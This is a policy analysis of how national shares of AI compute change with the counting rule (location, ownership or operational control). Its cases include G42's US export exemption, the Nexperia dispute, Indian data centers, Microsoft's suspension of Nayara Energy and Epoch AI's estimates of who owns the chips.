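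G42 isn't free to use even the chips it owns however it likes. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that in February the company announced a security framework with cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the framework could let American policymakers verify that nobody was improperly using the clusters G42 owns. Helberg called the arrangement voluntary, but G42 could get its chips only with American approval. The ownership rule still counts those chips as fully Emirati, even though G42 has accepted outside supervision of its choice of customers, which an owner is normally free to make.

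### Becoming a "US company" by April 2027

Since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy American chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which EnterpriseAM describes as the list of Washington's closest export control partners. Unlike most countries on that list, the UAE still faces a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exemptions for G42 and Core42, Emirati government agencies, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations, so BIS treats a ministry and a company it owns as different buyers, while the ownership rule attributes both to the same state.

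Under a binding note to the list of approved buyers, the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. But the note contains no exception for a company that has become American, and American companies need a place on the list too. Under a literal reading, a G42 with an American parent and head office would still need BIS to act, though the explanation implies that BIS would. A sale to one of the eight listed companies would avoid the problem, because their subsidiaries share their approval. Otherwise, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

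BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Elsewhere in the same rule it used the more precise "U.S.-headquartered", so it may have meant something else here. American export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply, and BIS did not answer the outlet's questions. The ownership rule gives different results depending on how the phrase is read.

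| What G42 might do | Ultimate parent afterwards | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Register in an American state | Emirati | UAE |
| Move its head office to the United States | Emirati | UAE |
| Put sensitive units under a separate, American-controlled board | Emirati | UAE |
| Sell a majority to one American company | American | United States |
| Sell a majority to many American investors | Depends on who can outvote whom | Unclear |

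If G42 sold a majority stake to one American company, the ownership count would move all its chips from the UAE to the United States, even if the machines, the engineers and the passwords stayed where they were. Moving G42's head office would not change the ownership count, but it could change the company's nationality under American law. For example, the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule requires only an American head office, although it covers Malaysia and four other countries, not the UAE.

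The last row of the table may be the most realistic. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites unnamed sources as saying that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. It also reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If dozens of American funds together bought 60% and he kept most of the rest, he would be the largest shareholder by far and could well continue to run the company. A count by country also cannot show whether the Emirati state or one member of its ruling family controls G42.

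Bloomberg reported exploratory sale talks in September, but June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure for it. The clause may simply give Washington a date to reconsider the arrangement, or something to trade for Emirati investment. The Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, so it may also want something similar in G42.

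Missing the deadline would probably delay G42's chip purchases more than reduce them. The UAE's licence applications now get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Licences can still take months and approval isn't guaranteed, but this is much better for G42 than a ban. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them the same legal and political control they would have over their own systems. If G42 became American, it would have to answer American warrants for customers' data anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would fatally damage the sales pitch.

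Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, initially received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300s. It still depends on a license that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user, according to EnterpriseAM, and the July rule doesn't mention it. Humain's American partners are more directly involved with the hardware than G42's shareholders are. In November 2025 Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center with xAI and a joint venture with Cisco and the chip designer AMD that aims for up to a gigawatt by 2030. Who owns the joint venture's chips for counting purposes will depend on how the three partners divide its shares and board seats. AMD will be both a supplier and an investor.

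### Gulf money in American compute

Emirati and Qatari investors hold stakes in American data centers and AI developers, and in some cases they own the chips as well. Core42 is expanding its site at Lake Mariner in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has signed a 20-megawatt lease in Minneapolis, with $550 million of financing from HSBC, according to EnterpriseAM. At Larkfield's ratio, 60 megawatts would be about 74,000 H100-equivalents. The ownership rule credits this compute to the UAE if Core42 holds title to the chips, although only American police could enter the site.

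Most of the Gulf's money is tied less directly to the machines. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American data center landlord, for about $40 billion. The sizes of some of these stakes are not public. EnterpriseAM reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 lists no Gulf investor because none has reached the 5% that requires disclosure. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of what Anthropic's investors expect, a fund could hold nearly $75 billion of the company's shares without being listed.

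Dividing compute by shareholding would give the Gulf states a share of American compute through such stakes. But a fund with 4% of the votes can't choose the directors or tell engineers what to run. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent most of the chips they use, so even if a fund bought all of Anthropic, other companies would still own most of the chips it runs on.

The better argument for counting passive stakes is that AI developers need enormous amounts of new money, and whoever supplies it can set conditions. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and lead investors normally negotiate the terms. Most of this influence ends when the money arrives. After that, a dissatisfied shareholder can complain, sell its stake or skip the next round, but none of these affects data centers that are already running.

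Stakes may instead give investors influence over governments. EnterpriseAM argues that Emirati investment in American AI companies gives the White House a reason to keep chips flowing to the UAE. Democrats in Congress have asked whether chip approvals were connected to a $500 million Emirati purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, Hindustan Times reports. If investments sway export policy, they affect how many chips the UAE can buy later. They still wouldn't let an Emirati official run anything on an American cluster, so the ownership rule is right to give passive stakes no weight.

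### A full owner loses control: Nexperia

Owning all of a company does not always bring control either. The Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, which makes simple chips in very large numbers, many of them for cars. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and a large packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to bar Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or operations without his approval. He feared that its know-how would leave Europe.

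Nexperia's European executives had meanwhile gone to court. By 7 October the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which hears disputes inside companies, had suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. It also handed the management of nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an independent administrator, who could vote them while Wingtech remained the owner.

Nexperia's nationality had also become a problem in Washington. The United States had put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024. On the day of Karremans's order, BIS published a rule that extended such restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, as Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025) explains. Unlike the headquarters test, it adds up the shares of several owners. The rule would have put Nexperia in the Netherlands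 under the same restrictions as Wingtech in China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026, unless the bureau extended the suspension.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese business from exporting its products, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of parts. Later that month the Chinese business told its employees to follow local management and said they could refuse instructions from outside. Head office stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that its plant cuts up and packages. China relaxed the export ban in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the company remained split. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended.

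At Nexperia, a Dutch minister and a Dutch court took control of the company's decisions away from its Chinese owner, and the plant in China stopped obeying the people now in charge. Something similar could happen at a data center. For instance, if Washington forced G42 to replace its managers, the staff of a G42 site in Abu Dhabi might keep taking orders from the old ones, with the Emirati government's support.

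A data center differs from a chip plant in its supplies and staff, though. The Dongguan workers knew how to run their machines, so they could ignore Nijmegen for as long as they had wafers. A breakaway data center could keep going more easily because it needs no daily deliveries except electricity and perhaps cooling water. But the people in the building may only replace faulty parts, and without the administrators they would be as helpless as police who hold Larkfield's buildings. If the administrators were local and joined in, the breakaway site would be in a stronger position than the Dongguan plant.

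## Counting compute by who can direct it or shut it off, with India as the test

If G42's local administrators did break away and take a site with them, they would still need electricity, spare parts and whatever management software their old head office used to run. Operational control consists of several powers, including control over these supplies, and different companies often hold them. The operational control rule credits every chip to the operator's home country, regardless of how these powers are divided. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates a country's sovereignty over AI infrastructure with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and act on them within local limits.

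### The parts of operational control

Who holds each part depends on how a site is organised. The table lists the usual holders for a hyperscaler's own site, a leased building where the tenant installs and operates its own chips, and a rented cluster, which is a group of linked machines that a cloud company owns and runs.

| Part | Hyperscaler's own site | Leased building with the tenant's chips | Rented cluster |
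|---|---|---|---|
| Site access | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Electricity | Grid company; hyperscaler's generators | Grid company; landlord's generators | Grid company; landlord's or cloud company's generators |
| Network links | Hyperscaler and telecoms carriers | Tenant, landlord and carriers | Cloud company and carriers |
| Administrator accounts | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Cloud company |
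| Control plane | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Cloud company |
| Encryption keys | Hyperscaler or its customers | Tenant | Tenant or cloud company |
| Allocation of machines | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Cloud company, within its contracts |
| Skilled staff | Hyperscaler | Landlord for the building, tenant for the machines | Cloud company |
| Spare parts and software updates | Hyperscaler and chip vendor | Tenant and chip vendor | Cloud company and chip vendor |

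Some disruptions affect a data center within minutes and others only after months. If a landlord locks the doors but leaves the power on, the machines keep running until a fault needs a technician. If a carrier cuts the network link, customers can't reach the machines, although a job with its data on site may keep running. If a chip vendor refuses to send spare parts, capacity declines slowly as broken machines go unrepaired.

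An administrator account gives its holder the right to issue commands to a cluster, and the control plane is the software that carries them out. An engineer with a valid account can do little if the control plane is down, and the control plane accepts commands only from account holders. A tenant renting a cluster also has accounts, but they cover only its own share of the machines, and the cloud company can close them.

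Encryption keys determine who can read the data and models on a site. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft lets some customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. S&P Global points out that encrypting stored data and data in transit does not help if a government can make the provider hand over the data in decrypted form. Confidential computing, a feature of some newer chips, reduces this risk by sealing data off while the chip works on it. But a tenant that withdraws its keys stops only its own work, and the operator can give the machines to someone else.

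Allocation is the choice of how many machines each customer gets. It becomes a considerable power when chips are short. A hyperscaler that develops its own models has to divide its chips between its researchers and its paying customers every day, and it can do so without involving anyone outside the company.

The skilled staff include the technicians who replace parts on site and the engineers who maintain the software, possibly from another continent. S&P Global notes that someone with administrative access can fall under the law of the country where they live or hold citizenship, wherever the machines are. Larkfield's cloud company from country C might employ its night-shift engineers in a sixth country, and no counting rule would reflect this.

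### Why stopping is easier than using

It is easier to get the power to shut down a site than the power to use it, largely for non-technical reasons.

Suppose a job at Larkfield needs all nine parts in the table. A party "holds" a part if it can supply that part and prevent anyone else from supplying it. A party can run the job against everyone else's wishes only if it holds all nine parts, but it can stop the job if it holds any one of them.

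A party that can use the site against all opposition holds all nine necessary parts, so it can also stop the site by withholding any of them. The grid company can stop the site but cannot use it. Only one party at a time can have the power to use the site against all opposition, while as many as nine could each have the power to stop it. Using the site therefore requires the consent of everyone who holds a necessary part. Larkfield's tenant from D does not hold most of the parts, and it can train its models every day only because none of the other parties withholds theirs.

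A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to use the compute than to stop it. If a group had an even and independent chance of getting each of the nine parts, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting all of them, which it needs to use the compute, and a 511 in 512 chance of getting at least one, which is enough to stop it. In practice, the parts come in bundles. Someone who gains the top administrator account probably also gains the control plane and the allocation of machines. With three bundles, the chances would be 1 in 8 for using and 7 in 8 for stopping. If one party held everything in a single bundle, the chances would be equal. A hyperscaler's own campus with its own gas turbines comes closest to that case, so the difference between the two powers matters least there and most at sites like Larkfield.

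Using a site requires nearly all of the parts, because real jobs don't need every part all the time. Generators can replace the grid for a while, a day-long job can do without replacement hardware, and new work doesn't need the previous tenant's keys. Longer jobs need more of the parts. Withholding a part to stop a site has no effect if the other side has a substitute for it.

At Larkfield, neither the authorities in A nor the cloud company from C can use the site without the other's consent, though together they easily could. The best argument for the operational control rule is that what the cloud company provides, such as the accounts and the control plane, is harder to replace. A could find other guards or another source of electricity, but it would struggle to find another company that could quickly take over 124,000 H100-equivalents running on somebody else's software. The rule therefore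 assigns the compute to the country that comes closest to being able to use the site. Assigning it all of the capacity overstates its position, because if A were hostile, the cloud company could only shut the site down.

### What happens on site when the link is cut

The control plane is the software that manages a cloud company's machines, while the chips in those machines do the calculations. When a customer requests a thousand machines, the control plane checks who is asking and how many machines the contract allows, assigns free ones, loads the right programs and connects the customer's storage. It then records usage for billing, watches for faults and moves work off broken machines. S&P Global considers the control plane the most important component for sovereignty, and notes that in the largest clouds the provider runs it and customers have limited access to it.

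The control plane needs few machines compared with the data centre it manages, and a cloud company can keep it there, in another city or at its headquarters abroad. If it is abroad and someone cuts the link, a training run with its code and data on site can often continue for some time. But nobody can start new jobs in the usual way, or add or remove users. The system also stops replacing failed machines automatically, and the largest training runs use so many chips at once that faults are routine. Access passes that the control plane normally renews will expire after hours or days, depending on how the operator has set them up.

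If a host government that fears a foreign shutdown cuts the cable, the operator's shutdown order can't arrive, but the site also loses the software that would make it useful. At best, the host keeps a few running jobs that it did not choose. S&P Global suggests putting trusted local staff in charge of the control plane, or obtaining technical means of checking and limiting what it can do.

Some sites don't depend on such a link. Some "sovereign" clouds only keep data in the country or let a local partner run the service, but Meinhardt and colleagues also describe clouds that operate entirely on the customer's premises or in a secure facility, where security-cleared local staff manage them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell versions, mostly for defence, national security and critical infrastructure. An air-gapped version has no internet connection and its control plane is on site, so cutting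 the cable would change little. The provider could still withhold updates, licences and spare parts, but this would take effect slowly. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how isolated some of these systems really are. Under the operational control rule, a disconnected site counts toward its host country if local staff run it, even when all the software is American.

### Who runs India's AI data centers

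India combines several of these arrangements, and its own conglomerates are among the companies behind them. Mint's *The great compute buildout* cites Boston Consulting Group figures showing that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only 3% of its data center capacity. Estimates of India's capacity in mid-2026 range from 1.6 to nearly 1.8 gigawatts, including ordinary servers as well as AI chips. *India's data centre moment as US voter backlash opens new opportunities* (Das and Shinde, 2026) reports that the property consultancy JLL expects 6 gigawatts by 2029, with hyperscalers behind almost 70% of the growth. The hyperscalers' share of that growth would be about 3 gigawatts, or half of all Indian capacity in 2029.

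| Site or scheme | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Country under the operational control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon sites | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | United States |
| Reliance's campus for Meta, Jamnagar | Probably Meta | Probably Meta; Reliance runs the building | Probably the United States |
| Larsen & Toubro's cluster, Chennai | Larsen & Toubro's subsidiary | The subsidiary, perhaps partly with Together AI | India |
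| The government's subsidised pool | Private companies | The same companies | India, if their parents are Indian |

The hyperscalers' own sites are the simplest to attribute. Microsoft opened a large data center in Hyderabad in August 2026, Amazon is expanding in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and Google is building a 1-gigawatt AI hub in Visakhapatnam for $15 billion. A company that runs its own chips at these sites has almost every form of control listed in the first table, while India controls the territory, the police and the power grid.

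The site at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, is harder to classify. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, agreed in June 2026 to develop 168 megawatts of data centre capacity there for Meta within two years. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) lists design, construction, utilities, renewable power, network connectivity and "managed services" among Reliance's tasks, while Meta leases capacity. Republic World's *Reliance and Meta to Build 168MW AI Data Centre in Gujarat* says Reliance's role includes operating the facility.

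Reliance is an operator under the broad test that Richardson and colleagues use, so by that test the site counts as Indian. Under the narrower test of who holds the administrator accounts, the operator is probably Meta, which intends to use the site for its own global infrastructure and has engineers to run it, although "managed services" could mean anything from changing filters to looking after servers. The companies have not said who will own the chips. The choice of test determines whether India or the United States is credited with the site's compute, which would be about 208,000 H100-equivalents at Larkfield's ratio if the 168 megawatts is all IT power, or 139,000 to 174,000 if it includes cooling and other overhead.

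Even the network at Jamnagar involves two companies. Republic World mentions the fibre network of Jio, Reliance's telecoms company, and nearby landing stations for undersea cables. Outlook Business' *Meta Bets on India* reports that Meta will also connect the site to Project Waterworth, its own undersea cable system. Meta could therefore reach the machines mostly over its own cable, but that cable comes ashore in India.

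In Chennai, an Indian company owns the chips and an American company is to use many of them. Larsen & Toubro, an engineering group, is installing more than 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips through its subsidiary LTN Compute, and aims to have them in service in January 2027. Voice&Data's *L&T expands Chennai AI data centre with Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that a long-term agreement with Together AI, an American cloud company, covers a significant portion of the chips. Free Press Journal's *L&T Bags Large AI Order In Chennai* (2026) reports that the group announced a further order on 23 November from a customer it did not name. The campus's first phase is designed for 250 megawatts, but 10,000 chips that each draw about twice as much power as an H100 would need only about 26 megawatts.

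Together AI sells computing to its own customers, so two cloud companies may share the work of operating the cluster. LTN Compute offers a "bare metal" service, renting out whole machines without management software. If Together AI takes that service, it will use its own control plane to decide which customer gets which machine, and LTN Compute will keep the hardware, the building and the ability to take the machines back. An American company would then direct most of the everyday use, while much of the power to shut the cluster off would be Indian. The operational control rule has to credit one country. India seems right, because Together AI has access only for as long as LTN Compute grants it, but crediting India hides how much of the work an American company directs.

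India's cabinet approved the government's own scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024. The scheme invites private companies such as Yotta and Tata Communications to offer their chips, and pays part of the price when approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent them. It buys no chips itself. By late 2025 the pool had roughly 38,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The companies run the machines, and the government influences who uses them by deciding who gets the subsidy, which doesn't require administrator access. If it stopped paying, its chosen users would lose their cheap access, but the chips would keep working for other customers. The government can shut these sites down through its powers over land and electricity, but it needs the companies' cooperation to use the sites.

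An outside count of Indian operators can easily go wrong, because missing information about a project's operator is weak evidence that the operator is Indian. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in India with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, and they list India among the countries where, as far as they know, neither the US nor China could reach data centers through operators. But they could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects in their worldwide dataset, and they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before Reliance and Meta announced Jamnagar.

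### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025 Microsoft used its power as an operator to suspend services to an Indian company, Nayara Energy. Nayara is a private oil refiner whose main refinery is at Vadinar in Gujarat. The European Union had put it under sanctions on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025).

The case involved office software and cloud tools, not AI chips. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* mentions Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Nayara switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, for basic communication, but Rediff could not recover the emails and files stored with Microsoft. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was restricting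 access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" although Nayara had paid for its licences in full.

Nayara applied to the Delhi High Court for urgent interim relief under the Arbitration and Conciliation Act. On 28 July Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, formally calling on it to respond. On 30 July the court heard that the services had been restored. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara then withdrew its petition and that the judge left it free to return if it had further grievances. Nayara later said that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. That overstates the result, because the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

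It isn't clear why Microsoft restored Nayara's service. The lawsuit may have worried it, since its Indian subsidiary has to obey Indian courts. But Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was in talks with the European Union about continuing the service, so it may have received some reassurance from Brussels.

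The suspension is useful evidence about AI compute because a cloud company can close an account for AI chips in much the same way as one for email. Microsoft, an American company, withdrew a service from an Indian customer because of European sanctions. The operational control rule would credit Microsoft's capacity in India to the United States, but the pressure came from the European Union, which was neither Microsoft's home nor the place hosting the capacity. A large operator has to consider the law of every place where it does a lot of business, so other governments besides its own can get it to stop serving a customer.

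An AI developer might be in a worse position than Nayara. The refiner found another email service within days, but a developer that lost access to ten thousand chips would have to find another company with that many to spare. It would still have its past work if it had kept a copy of its model and data elsewhere.

### Cloud operators as a hook for regulation

If a sanctions law can work through an operator, so could a law on AI safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments regulate the most advanced AI development through the companies that supply the computing. The proposal follows the example of banks, which have to verify customers and stop illicit payments, and airlines, which have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Few companies can supply enough chips for the largest models, so a regulator would have few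 firms to deal with.

Under the proposal, operators protect models and data from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify that customers are doing what they claim, and enforce rules by restricting access. They already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Multiplying the number of chips a customer has by their speed, the hours of use and a typical utilisation rate gives an estimate of the customer's total compute. By Heim and colleagues' arithmetic, a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. Larkfield has the capacity of about twice that many H100s.

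Operators can see much less of what their customers compute. Heim and colleagues consider it likely that an operator could tell whether a large customer is training a model or running a finished one. To confirm which data went into the training, the operator would need to see the customer's code or data, which its contracts normally forbid. Confidential computing might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Operators already close customers' accounts routinely, however.

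The proposal works across borders largely because it relies on the power to shut off compute, which a cloud company can do abroad without the host country's help. But if the company's home government wanted it to run particular work at the foreign site, the host would have to let the site operate and keep it supplied with electricity.

Governments have less leverage through the operator when it is also the developer. If Meta runs its own chips at Jamnagar, there is no independent cloud company to keep records on it or cut it off. Heim and colleagues warn that linked companies could collude on false reports, and suggest extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. They also want operators to share some information with one another, because a developer could split a training run between several operators so that each sees only a harmless-looking part.

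### Why host states may resist

Governments that host foreign operators have reasons to object to this arrangement. An operator that has to report on its customers to Washington may have to break local privacy law. Heim and colleagues point to the European Court of Justice, which has struck down two successive agreements on data transfers between Europe and the United States. They also expect states to be tempted to misuse any access such a system gave them, and cite an American surveillance law under which Microsoft had to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts in 2022.

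Operators can't easily reassure hosts by promising to stay neutral. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies should act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks. Five years later it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia, while SpaceX supplied satellite internet. Most European governments presumably approved, but a government that expects to be on the other side of a future conflict would have reason to distrust such promises.

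Each time the United States uses its authority over American operators abroad, it gives host countries another reason to favour local ones. Heim and colleagues say India, Britain and Japan are exploring more computing capacity of their own, and warn that this self-reliance could reduce their interest in common rules. Other states might advertise light regulation to attract data centers, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. American rules that apply only to American operators would then drive the customers that most need monitoring to other providers.

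Heim and colleagues answer this in part by letting allied governments receive the reports. An American operator would tell the customer's own government about its large training runs, and that government would share some of the information with Washington. They also suggest a club of countries that accept the same oversight in return for access to advanced chips. The club would use American power over future chips to win agreement to controls on installed ones, so it would do nothing to calm fears of American dominance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stronger version of this objection, that the ability to disable chips remotely would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, control over an essential layer of other countries' infrastructure. At Larkfield, it would give the chip vendor's country, E, an immediate power to stop the computing,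 which E lacks today.

India has so far resisted foreign operators less than the Nayara case might lead one to expect. The government subsidises Indian operators and requires companies to store some data in the country, but it also courts foreign ones. Mint reports that the 2026 budget offers eligible foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from approved Indian data centers. Each hyperscaler that accepts will add to India's total under the location rule, but will also bring in an operator that another government can order to shut customers out. India seems willing to accept that risk for the investment, perhaps because it keeps a power of its own over the same data centers.

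## How national totals change with the counting rule

India's tax holiday should raise India's total under the location rule and the American total under the ownership and operational control rules. Measuring these shifts worldwide would require a list of every AI data center with its location, owner and operator. The public lists are all partial. Researchers built each one for a particular purpose, and people who quote the results often mix up what each list measures.

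### Counting cloud regions

For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins checked what six cloud companies offered for rent in October 2023, using the companies' websites and customer interfaces. Three of the companies were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). The study listed every cloud region, a group of linked data centers that the provider names after a nearby city, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the five chips.

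China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, but the Chinese regions had older chips. Nineteen of them offered the V100, which dates from 2017. Only eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. No Chinese region had it because American export controls covered it from its launch.

A count of regions gives a site with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten people from cloud companies, policy and research to find out how much this mattered. None could or would give numbers, because cloud companies treat the distribution of their chips as highly confidential. But they generally agreed that an American region probably held more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere, so counting chips would have favoured the United States much more. The census also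 leaves out Google's own chips and the private clusters of companies like Meta.

Malaysia, the Gulf and India had little AI compute on offer before their building booms. Malaysia had one cloud region with AI chips, all of them V100s, and India had three regions with AI chips. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, but none offered any of the five chips.

### Counting clusters and shipments

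Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, came closer to measuring capacity by adding up the performance of 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of linked AI chips) from 2019 to 2025. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%.

The database is now called Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, and it gives the same shares as of May 2025. *US vs China*, an unsigned dashboard built on the data, puts the database's coverage at 10 to 20% of the performance of the world's clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the database in their own charts, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. The researchers probably missed Chinese clusters at a higher rate than American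 ones. If the rates were equal, the 75% would still be about right.

These shares are by location. Richardson and colleagues note that Pilz and his co-authors recognise that a cluster's owner may come from another country, but compare countries by territory anyway. Others describe the shares as control or ownership. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, states that the United States "controls about 75%" of the most advanced AI compute, and a summary of the research that Human Progress reprints has the country "owning" that share. This wording does little harm when most of the clusters in the United States also belong to American companies, but it would be badly wrong for Malaysia. The database lists each cluster's country, owner and users separately, so an analyst could re-sort the clusters it covers by owner.

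The newest location estimate uses customs records, so it covers far more chips than earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which introduced the estimate in October 2026, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and can be traced from there through trade records. The American share was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures given in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

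Customs records can miss smuggled servers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. A count based on Malaysia's records would therefore attribute about $3 billion of servers to Malaysia that a count based on China's records would attribute to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

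These researchers all count by location, yet China's share is 27% of cloud regions with AI chips, 18% of AI chips by number, 15% of the performance of known clusters, or about 10% of all compute supplied since 2022. The dates and coverage differ, but much of the spread comes from the unit of measurement. Counting regions or chips ignores chip speed, and China's chips are slower on average. It is therefore worth checking that both counts use H100-equivalents before debating whether to count by location or ownership.

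### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the main source for the ownership rule. Because its estimates start from what chip vendors tell investors, they can cover most of the world's chips without recording where the chips are. Epoch AI left location out of the project's scope but notes that American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so the American share under the ownership rule was at least 71%.

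Two other American companies raise the American-owned share. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 550,000, or 1.4 million together. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's stock had passed 15 million, so the two companies held at most about 9% of it. Including them brings American ownership to about 80%, or a little less if the stock was well above 15 million. Smaller American owners, such as Tesla with a reported 120,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the share further.

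Under the location rule, the American share of new compute was about 72% in 2025 and lower before that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If total supply grew at a similar rate, the United States held roughly 69% of the accumulated stock at the end of 2025. Counting by ownership instead would then add around ten percentage points to the American total. This difference represents American companies' chips abroad minus foreign-owned chips in the United States, such as those the Emirati company Core42 has in New York. But one figure comes from customs records and the other from company revenue, and errors in either could account for several of the ten points.

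Epoch AI's attribution is also looser than this report's ownership rule, since Epoch AI assigns chips "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". For instance, it credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. This does not change the American total if those investors are American, but Epoch AI does not list them.

Epoch AI infers China's total partly from the type of chip. It assumes that Chinese companies bought the H20, H800 and A800, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. It also assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers, because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. It estimates official Nvidia compute in China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100-equivalents and lists smuggled chips as a separate category of owner. When it launched the data in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judged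 that smuggling was unlikely to close much of the gap with the American hyperscalers, because that would take millions of chips.

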